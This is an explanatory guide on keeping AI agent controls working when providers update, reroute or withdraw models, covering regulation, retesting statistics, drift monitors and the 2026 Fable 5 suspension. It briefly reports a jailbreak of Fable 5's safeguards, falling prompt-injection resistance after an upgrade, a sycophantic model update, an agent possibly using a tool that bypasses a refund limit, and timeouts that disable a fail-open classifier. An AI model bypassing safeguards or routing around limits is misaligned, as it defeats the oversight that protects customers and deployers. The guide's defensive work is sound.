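The OCC gave generative and agentic AI separate treatment in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November 2026. The title is the US government's new term for AI. The accompanying framework for bank examiners ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure, so a simple agent that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text (OCC, 2026). One of the framework's six pillars, "assurance", concerns evidence that controls continue to operate effectively.

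According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system only once may be insufficient when its outputs vary or when updates, prompts or third parties change its behaviour. Much the same reasoning counts against benchmarking a model-enforced control. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists testing controls and keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions.

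The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks still have good reason to prepare, because US regulators have been asking them what limits they place on agents, how they approve and track agents' actions, and how they can shut agents down, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank with a tested register could answer most of those questions.

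Outside banking, much of the guidance is voluntary. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines use inspection for the inventory check described earlier. NIST has been developing AI overlays, which select and adapt controls from SP 800-53 for particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. Six government agencies published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, in May 2026.

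| Text | Whom it addresses | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| AS 2201 | Auditors of US public companies' internal control over financial reporting | Yes |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | No, and they exclude generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | OCC examiners | It creates no new requirements for banks |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and anyone else who adopts it | Yes for federal agencies, except for national security systems |
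| NIST overlays for AI | Organisations that use SP 800-53 | Not by themselves |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Auditors of AI providers and users | No |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Organisations that adopt agents | No |

A contract can bind the companies that sign it to a voluntary text, and it can give the deployer rights that none of these texts guarantees. Boyd recommends clauses on notice of material changes, audit rights and cooperation with investigations. Notice is particularly valuable for a model-enforced control, because without it the deployer may keep relying on test results from a model it no longer uses.

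## What happens to controls when the model is updated?

The September result for the approval sentence, 58 of 60 deletions, applies to one version of the model. The provider usually decides how long that version stays available. The customer-records agent requests its model by an alias, so a newer version could replace the current one overnight.

The company then has to run the replacement test. The hard parts are noticing the change and running enough cases to learn something.

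### Four kinds of change

| Change | What happens | Warning the deployer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Moved alias | The provider points a name at a newer snapshot | Release notes, if someone reads them |
| Change behind a fixed name | The name stays the same, but the provider alters the software, settings or model behind it | Often none |
| Scheduled retirement | The provider stops serving the old version on a set date | Usually weeks or months of notice |
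| Rerouting by a safeguard | The provider's safety system sends some requests to another model | Depends on whether the response names the model that wrote it |

Model aliases are designed to switch to newer versions. Google Cloud said in 2025 that its auto-updated Gemini aliases always pointed to the latest stable version, with no change to the customer's code. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, also from 2025, the company typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release and recommended using specific model versions in production.

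An assessor can't tell from a model's name alone whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot, and has to look up each name in the provider's documentation. For example, before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's name and offered a shorter alias without one. Since that generation, its undated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, have been fixed snapshots.

Output can change even when the model snapshot is fixed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the API, the interface that customers' software calls. The bugs included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Because the bugs were accidental, customers could not have learned of them in advance from release notes.

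A scheduled retirement is easier to notice, especially if requests start to fail. Some providers instead redirect requests to another model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that from 3 December 2026 Google sends requests for one version of its Omni Flash model to the next version, at the new version's prices. A third-party monitor, *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on its cloud from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement. A redirect keeps the agent running, but on a model the deployer may never have tested.

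A provider's safeguard reroutes only the requests it flags as risky, and many of a deployer's controls exist for just such requests. If it reroutes 1% of requests, 300 ordinary test runs will include only about three of them. The assessor should find out which model receives the rerouted requests and test that model directly under its own name.

### What the providers promise

The main providers publish their terms, and OpenAI promises longer notice than Anthropic does in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

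| Provider | Minimum notice of retirement | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | The standard API rejects requests |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail with a "not found" error |
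| Google Cloud, 2026 | Lists a retirement date for each model, or states that it has announced none | Requests typically fail with a "not found" error |

These terms can change too. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice. Anthropic now also publishes the earliest date it may retire each active model, usually a year after release. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5, and customers had until 22 January 2027 to test and move to a replacement, which included the year-end holidays.

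According to OpenAI's list, the company gave notice on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises six in its policy for generally available models. A deployer should plan around the date listed for its own model and have its test cases ready before any notice arrives.

The retirement date also depends on where the company gets the model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but plans to keep it in the API until 1 April 2027. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

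Switching from a snapshot to its alias doesn't avoid a retirement. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the gpt-5-mini alias would still work after the snapshot behind it was shut down. OpenAI's list gives both names the same shutdown date.

A provider can retire parts of a control other than the agent's model. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and its evaluation tool for shutdown on 30 November 2026. A company that used both would have to move the text of its model-enforced controls and the tests for them. Fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, are shut down with the models they came from. A company that fine-tuned a small model as a classifier to screen tool calls would lose that second-model control on the day the original model was retired. It might struggle to rebuild the control, because OpenAI will stop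 accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

Tursio sells a search tool that uses a language model to turn questions in ordinary English into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4-32k, the model Tursio had built on. Tursio's prompts had passed every test on that model, but they passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Among other errors, the newer models invented column names and left out sorting steps that a question only implied. After Tursio rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, they passed every test on GPT-4.1.

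Both perfect scores result partly from the method. Tursio had stabilised its prompts on the old model, so a new model could only match the old model's score or fall below it. Tursio then revised the prompts until the new model passed the same tests. It recognised that such tests protect only the current workload, so it built a second test set for future migrations, with 110 questions drawn from its customers' real use.

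The company traces many of the GPT-4.1 failures to how the model interprets instructions. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for the model, which Tripathi and colleagues quote, GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely and infers unstated ones less. That could weaken the approval sentence, because a model that reads "before deleting a record" literally might not apply it to a merge, even though the merge removes a duplicate.

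A model that follows instructions more literally may also be easier to attack. Zang, in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, reports a test of a customer's agent before and after a move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The agent's resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71%. The failures occurred because GPT-4.1 more literally followed instructions hidden in documents that the agent retrieved.

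This is the most relevant of these measurements because it concerns the security of a customer's agent, but it is weak evidence. Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes software for such tests, and he gives no sample size. The two percentages could come from as few as 17 cases per model, with 16 passes before the upgrade and 12 after it. Chance could explain the difference in a sample that small, though almost certainly not in one of several hundred cases.

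Chishti and colleagues compared more versions on a small set of 25 prompts, which they wrote to cover authentication code, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models through the web interface. Authentication and database code stayed stable. Structured output changed more: one version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in data the prompt hadn't requested. Either change might seem minor to a developer but could break a harness that expects an exact format. If the broken output is a risk label or a request for approval, a control can stop working too.

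They also saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Ordinary randomness is at least as plausible an explanation, because their repeated runs of identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, a trait that code can't easily check. When a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication, ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you", according to a CNN report cited in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's AI site. A deployer whose prompt included a rule against sycophancy couldn't have used code to enforce it instead, and only OpenAI could reverse the update.

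The same post summarises research by The Future Society, a civil-society group, on 143 changelogs that five AI developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on safety and security. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes updates that added features or brought a model to new platforms, such as an iPhone app. The study classified announcements and didn't test how the models behaved, but it shows that deployers can't expect many release notes to be about safeguards.

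Earlier work on drift adds little about current models. A 2023 study of GPT-4, cited by Chishti and colleagues, found that the share of the model's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% in three months, but a change in formatting alone can lower that share.

There is therefore little public evidence on deployed controls. These studies show that updates can break behaviour an application relies on, but none reports a control's failure rate on two model versions along with the number of cases tested. A company has to measure how often its own controls fail.

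### Which controls need a new test

| Class | What to test after the agent's model changes |
|---|---|
| Model-enforced | The whole control |
| Second-model | How often it misses bad actions, because the new model may word its actions differently; also test it when the second model changes |
| Human-enforced | Any text the model writes for reviewers, and how many requests they now receive |
| Code-enforced | Any input the model supplies, and whether the new model uses routes that bypass the control |

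For example, a more capable model may find the payments tool that bypasses the £100 refund limit, even if its predecessor never used it, so the assessor should check the limit's coverage again.

### Running the replacement test

The assessor should change only the model between the two versions tested, and record the hash of the prompt, the tool descriptions, the harness settings and the exact model names. Keeping everything else the same isn't always possible. Since its API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic has rejected requests that set the temperature, so a deployer can't lower it to make the outputs more alike.

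Each test case should target one control. For the approval sentence, the cases would include ordinary deletion requests from the logs, the same requests reworded, merges that remove a record, long conversations that push the rule far back in the context, and records containing hidden instructions. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set allows comparison over time, and the fresh set shows whether someone has tuned the prompt to the permanent one.

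The assessor should score the model's tool calls, not what it says in the conversation. As Zang points out, a model can refuse to write malware and still carry out a malicious tool call. In a test environment, the database log shows whether the model tried to delete a record before anyone approved the deletion.

The company should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the new model achieves, particularly when the old one is about to be retired. Chishti and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that must have a pass rate above 95% for complex code, format structured output perfectly and commit no security violations. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their own experiment by intuition, and that strict thresholds can cause false alarms while lenient ones can hide real problems.

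If the new version fails, someone may be able to rewrite the prompt. The company then has to retest every control that shares the prompt, because fixing one control can damage another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to a prompt for Qwen 2.5, a small open model. On a test of answering from documents with citations, its passes fell from 26 out of 30 to nine.

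Once the new version passes, the company can release it to a small share of users first. This catches common problems but provides little evidence about rare actions. If the agent deletes 60 records a month, a new version that gets 5% of the work will handle about three of those deletions. The company can get more evidence by giving the new version copies of real requests and recording its proposed actions without carrying them out.

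The company also needs to be able to switch back to the old model. It should keep the old prompt with the old snapshot, because a prompt rewritten for the new model may work badly on the old one. The option to switch back ends when the provider retires the snapshot, and may end sooner. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them, though it didn't retire the models. After that, a company that had never run those models couldn't adopt one as its fallback.

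### How many runs are enough

Suppose the new version asks for approval in all 300 test deletions. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, the bound is 0.99%, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

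| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Detecting a difference between two versions takes more runs. If the old version fails at rate *p*₁ and the new one at rate *p*₂, the number needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per version.

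| Failure rate, old to new | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | About 135 |
| 2% to 8% | About 200 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | About 3,820 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

Commey suggests keeping 50 to 200 cases that a team can run on every change. By this calculation, 200 cases would reliably reveal a fourfold rise from 2% but would often miss a doubling. The customer-records agent makes 60 deletions a month and would take 19 months to make 1,140 real deletions, so the assessor has to create most of the cases.

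A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough to approve an update, since a small test will often produce it even when the new version is worse. It's safer to set a maximum failure rate and require the upper bound on the new version's failure rate to fall below it. If the maximum is 2%, the new version can fail at most once in 300 runs. A version that really fails 1% of the time meets that limit, but it would pass the test only about 20% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the company can allow 12 failures, and the same version would pass about 79% of the time. Extra runs therefore make the company less likely to reject a good update, as well as less likely to accept a bad one.

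The company also has to allow for the number of controls it tests. If it compares 40 unchanged controls and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%. Before acting on an alarm, the company can repeat the test on new cases.

### Why the bound covers only the cases sampled

The 1% bound, like the range calculated from the September logs, applies only to requests sampled in the same way as those in the test. It doesn't apply to unusual wordings or requests that an attacker chooses.

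Repeating the same cases doesn't solve this. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 cases repeated ten times each. If repeated runs of a case have outcomes that correlate at 0.5, the formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about 2.2 also applies here. The 300 runs are then equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If each case always gives the same result, the company has only 30 independent observations and the bound is 9.5%. New cases therefore usually add more information than repeated runs, though each case still needs several runs to show whether its result is stable.

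Even when the bound is valid, a failure rate just below 1% may be acceptable for deletions that staff can reverse from a backup, but not for payments that nobody can recover.

### Counting disagreements between versions

Averages can hide changes in individual cases. A new version might fix nine old failures and introduce nine others, leaving the overall rate the same. Researchers call cases that passed on the old version and fail on the new one "negative flips". Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of how often two consecutive versions of a system behave differently:

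D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* gives the type of outcome that each version produces, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. To estimate *D*, the assessor runs the same cases on both versions and divides the number of cases with different outcomes by the total. For the approval control, the outcomes could be "asked first", "deleted without asking" and "refused". A version that refuses every deletion would never delete without approval, but the assessor would see from its high *D* that it had stopped doing the job.

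A high *D* can also reflect improvements. *D* doesn't capture changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness separately.

Suppose the assessor runs 300 cases once on each version and scores them as passes or failures.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 285 | 9 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 3 |

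The failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. The two versions' results differ on 12 of 300 cases, so *D* is also 4%. But two runs of the same version would differ on about 3.9% of cases if each run failed at random 2% of the time (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). The assessor should therefore run the old version twice and use the rate at which those two runs differ as the baseline for *D*.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of nine or more going against the new version would be about 7%. The result is therefore suspicious but not conclusive. The assessor can then run the nine negative flips another 20 times on each version. A case that fails 18 times on the new version and never on the old is a real regression, while one that fails once on each was probably noise.

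### Detecting an unannounced change

Before using statistics, the deployer should collect whatever the provider discloses. The harness can log the model name in every response and raise an alarm when it changes. OpenAI includes a shutdown date in its machine-readable list of models, which a script can check daily. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model to find forgotten applications that still request an old version.

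None of this reveals when a model changes but keeps the same name, so the deployer also has to test the model's behaviour regularly. For this reason, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend evaluating continuously, not only before a release.

In a simple version, a script sends the same 50 deletion requests to a test environment each morning and raises an alarm if the model fails to ask first in at least four of them. The larger the rise in the model's failure rate, the more likely the alarm is to go off.

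| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1.8% | 56 days |
| 4% | 14% | 7 days |
| 10% | 75% | 1 to 2 days |

This schedule would produce a false alarm roughly every two months and could take a week to detect a doubling of the failure rate. A running total detects small, lasting changes better. Each day, the script adds the number of failures to the total and subtracts 1.5, which is between the one failure expected at a 2% rate and the two expected at 4%. It resets a negative total to zero and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The deployer can set that limit by simulating months of results at the normal failure rate.

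Failures are rare, so a method that uses every response can detect a change sooner than one that counts only failures. In a permutation test, the deployer collects, say, 200 responses from a known period and 200 recent ones to the same prompts. It measures a difference between the groups, such as in average length or how often they include a tool call. It then shuffles the old and new labels within each prompt 1,000 times and measures the difference after each shuffle. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test can also detect harmless changes, so an alarm doesn't show that a control has failed, but it is a reason to run the replacement test.

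*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a similar check on the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. Software converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the lists from a set of approved runs, then measures the angle between that average and the average from recent runs. A large angle means that the agent's stated reasoning has changed.

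They found that the alarm threshold is easy to set wrongly. In their simulation, the approved set for high-risk agents had 500 samples, and each recent group had 100. Splitting the 500 in half to estimate normal variation gave a threshold so strict that the monitor flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This happened because an average of 100 samples varies more than an average of 250. When they drew simulated groups of 500 and 100 instead, the monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten unchanged ones.

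That result comes from artificial data with a large, deliberate change, and the test did not involve a language model. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not match how it produced its answer. The lesson about group sizes applies to other drift monitors too.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The provider may have changed the model, its safety settings or the software that serves it, or the deployer's staff may have edited the prompt. Comparing the hashes of the prompt and harness settings is a sensible first step, because the deployer can do that without the provider's help.

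Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes and restore it only after it passes its tests again. That is reasonable for an agent that can move large sums, but it would stop useful work each time a provider released an update. For the customer-records agent, the company could switch to a read-only credential. The agent could still suggest merges while staff check whether the new version asks before deleting records.

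## What happens to controls when a provider withdraws the model?

The deployer has time to test the next version against the old one before a scheduled retirement. But providers have also withdrawn models with a few days' notice or none, and then the deployer has to rely on whatever it has already prepared.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the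 company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer from both models. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the danger and found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would face criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

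The often-repeated figure of 90 minutes to comply comes from an anonymous source quoted by Axios. As relayed by Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), officials called Anthropic at 1 pm and ordered it to roll back the models, then sent the letter later that afternoon. It's unclear whether the 90 minutes ran from the call or the letter, and Anthropic's statement doesn't mention the 90-minute figure. Customers had no advance notice in either case.

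The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after an 18-day standoff according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

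Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A deployer returning to Fable 5 therefore had to run the replacement test again.

There is little evidence of how the suspension affected deployers. NDTV collected comments from five executives at Indian companies, including Ashish Tandon of the security firm Indusface, who said teams lost access "with no warning and no recourse". None named a company whose controls had failed. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies are likely to have built much on it. The case shows how quickly a model can become unavailable, but it provides almost no evidence of what then happens to controls.

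### Windsurf and Cursor

Companies also withdraw models for business reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the Claude 3 model capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude, and users could connect their own Anthropic accounts.

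Cursor, another coding tool, had much more time. SpaceX bought it in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to end the contract on 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of control, and OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. OpenAI explained that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It also said it wouldn't supply Cursor with future models.

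The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, which keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds newer ones. A customer that had prepared for 12 November didn't need its plan that day, but it could not have known this in September.

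Cursor itself could probably have coped with losing OpenAI's models. Its co-founder Michael Truell put their share of user traffic at about 5%, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). But some customers may have run every automated code review on an OpenAI model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that customers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent requests, but not for automations, background agents or the command-line tool. That workaround would have restored the features developers use directly, but automated checks that relied on an OpenAI model could have stopped.

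### Why the cause matters

| Cause | Example | Notice to the customer | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | The provider's other models; other providers |
| Commercial decision | Windsurf; Cursor | Under five days; 76 days | The same model through another host or the customer's own account |
| Safety pause by the provider | OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update | Often none | An earlier version |
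| Outage | A failed data centre or faulty software release | None | The same model on another host, if the fault doesn't affect both |

The causes of a withdrawal can overlap. The US government acted on a safety concern, and OpenAI's reasons for leaving Cursor included its responsibility for how customers use its more capable models. The most practical way to classify a withdrawal is by who made the decision, because whoever made it usually also decides when the model comes back.

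The cause of a withdrawal also determines which fallback works. In June 2026, an older Claude model would have helped, but buying Fable 5 through a second cloud wouldn't have, because the order covered the model wherever it ran. In Windsurf's case, Anthropic had restricted one customer, so the same models from another host were useful, but other Claude models bought directly from Anthropic were not a dependable alternative. A company that prepares for only one cause may lose its fallback along with the model.

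### Loss of service and loss of control

When a model disappears, the company may lose the work the agent did, the controls that depended on the model, or both.

Suppose the support agent pays refunds, and its prompt includes an instruction to flag any customer who asks for a third refund in a month. If the agent stops and refunds are delayed, customers complain and somebody looks into it. But if staff start paying the refunds themselves and nobody checks for repeat requests, the company has kept the service but lost a control. Customers are satisfied, so the problem may first appear months later in the accounts.

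Most published advice after June was about keeping services running. Chandrakant Agrawal, the chief executive of AppSquadz, told NDTV that companies should build abstraction layers, software that lets them switch between providers. These layers shorten an interruption, but they also make it easier to move the work to an untested model without anyone noticing. A company that measures its preparation only by how fast the agent is running again can get a good result even if half the agent's controls have stopped working.

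Some agents provide a service that is itself a control. Amit Relan, the chief executive of mFilterIt, gave the example of companies that use outside AI systems for fraud detection and compliance. If a fraud-detection agent stops, payments continue without it unless someone has made them depend on it.

### Working the removal test

To run the removal test, the assessor goes through the control register assuming that everything the provider hosts is gone: the model, its trained refusals, any classifiers or filters the provider runs, and any logs kept only in the provider's console. What remains depends on how the company responds, so each control needs three answers.

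In this example, the support agent merges records and pays refunds, and the replacement model comes from another provider.

| Control | The agent stops | Staff take over | Another model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask before deleting a record" in the prompt | Not needed | Gone | Continues untested |
| The model's trained refusals | Not needed | Gone | Replaced by different refusals, untested |
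| Provider's filter for card numbers | Not needed | Gone | Gone, unless the new provider has one |
| Refund classifier hosted by the same provider | Not needed | Gone | Gone |
| £100 limit in the refund tool | Survives | Survives only if staff use that tool | Survives |
| Harness log | Keeps old entries | Misses the staff's work | Survives |
| Logs kept only by the provider | May be out of reach | May be out of reach | May be out of reach |
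| Nightly backup of the records | Survives | Survives | Survives |

**The agent stops.** This is usually the safest response, because an agent that takes no actions needs few controls, but it can leave work half done. If the model disappears after the agent has copied Ana Ruiz's details into one record but before it removes the duplicate, staff have to find and finish the merge. Jobs the agent has already scheduled will still run. The assessor should check what happens to unfinished steps, pending approvals and scheduled jobs, and whether anything else relied on the agent's checks.

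**Staff take over.** Staff may use a route that bypasses even code-enforced controls. The refund tool's £100 limit doesn't apply to an employee who logs in to the payment system directly. If that system allows £1,000, the limit has risen tenfold without anyone changing a setting. Someone may also give staff broad emergency access to clear the backlog and forget to revoke the access afterwards.

If the agent pays 400 refunds a day and a careful manual refund takes five minutes, processing them by hand takes about 33 staff hours a day, or nearly five full-time people. With only two people available, the company must either delay refunds or check them less carefully. It should decide which in advance, because a tired team will probably rush the checks.

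**Another model takes over.** The code-enforced limits on the agent's route stay in place, but the instructions in the prompt now depend on a model that behaves differently. The new model may follow them better than the old one did, but the assessor still marks them "untested" rather than "working". A provider's filter is easy to forget because it was never in the deployer's own code. If the first provider blocked card numbers by default and the second doesn't, the agent may start to reveal them even though nobody at the company changed a rule.

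Under all three responses, a deployer that needs to reconstruct what its agent did just before a suspension should keep its own record of every request, response and tool call. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, but that copy is for its own use in investigating jailbreaks, meaning ways of bypassing the model's safeguards.

### A monitor that fails while the agent keeps running

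A provider's withdrawal may affect only the model that checks the agent. Suppose the deployer has followed the advice to avoid related models for both jobs, so the support agent runs on one provider's model and the refund classifier on another's. If the second provider withdraws the classifier's model, the agent still works and every refund goes through on time, but without the classifier's check.

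What happens next depends on how the harness handles a failed call to the classifier. The harness sends each refund to the classifier and waits five seconds for an answer. If the call fails, the code can block the refund (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). A developer may have chosen to fail open so that a brief network fault wouldn't hold up customers. That may be reasonable for a ten-second fault, but the same code lets every refund through for as long as the model is gone.

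Suppose two of the 400 daily refunds are fraudulent and the classifier misses 10% of fraud. Over 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, about four fraudulent refunds would normally get past it. If the classifier were unavailable for those 19 days and the harness failed open, all 38 would get through.

The monitoring screen makes this worse, because it shows no alerts, as it would during a good month. The deployer can count the classifier's decisions and raise an alarm when they fall below the number of refunds. It can also send a fake refund every hour that the classifier must reject, and alert a person if the rejection doesn't come back. The second method also catches a classifier that answers every request with "approved".

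Failing open also means that an attacker who can make the classifier time out, perhaps by filling a refund request with thousands of words, can switch off the control without manipulating any model's decision.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) recommends failing closed whenever the system can't verify a policy, an approval or other information that matters to the decision. In its design, an agent can propose a payment but only separate software can authorise it. In a scripted test with no live model, this design rejected all 36 unauthorised actions, while a version that checked policy in the agent's own orchestration software let 20 through. None of the 12 scenarios simulated an outage of the controls, so the paper's advice on outages rests on reasoning alone.

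The reasoning for failing closed is persuasive for payments and deletions, but a long stoppage puts pressure on staff to disable the check. A deployer can reduce that pressure by setting different rules for different actions. For example, while the classifier is unavailable, the harness could continue to answer questions, hold refunds above £20 for a person to review, and refuse deletions.

### Preparing a fallback model and a manual route

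A fallback model is useful for control only if it has passed the replacement test, with the prompt and harness it would use, before the deployer needs it. The deployer should record the result in the register and keep the test cases in its own files, not only with the provider.

Some of the preparation is administrative. The fallback needs an account, a spending limit, a signed contract and approval to receive customer data, all of which are hard to arrange at short notice. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, head of security at the password manager Dashlane, says companies should build systems that let them replace the model, and should know what data flows where. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint suggests in the same article a mix that includes older models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can't remotely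 switch off an open-weight model that the deployer runs on its own servers, but the deployer then has to supply any filters and monitoring that a provider used to run.

The harness should switch only to models on a list of tested ones. Whenever it switches, it should log the change and notify the owner of each affected control. Permissions can also be narrower on the fallback model than on the main one.

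Companies need a manual route for actions that can't wait. Gong and colleagues want companies to define its own authorisation level, eligible approvers, evidence requirements and a way to reconcile the work afterwards, before an outage happens. Otherwise, they warn, the workaround becomes an "ungoverned bypass". For the support agent, the instructions might read: "Two named team leaders may pay refunds through the refund tool, up to £100 each. A second person checks any refund to a customer who has already had one that month. Staff enter each payment on the outage sheet, and finance compares the sheet with the payment log within two working days of the agent's return."

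### Contract terms and exit rehearsals

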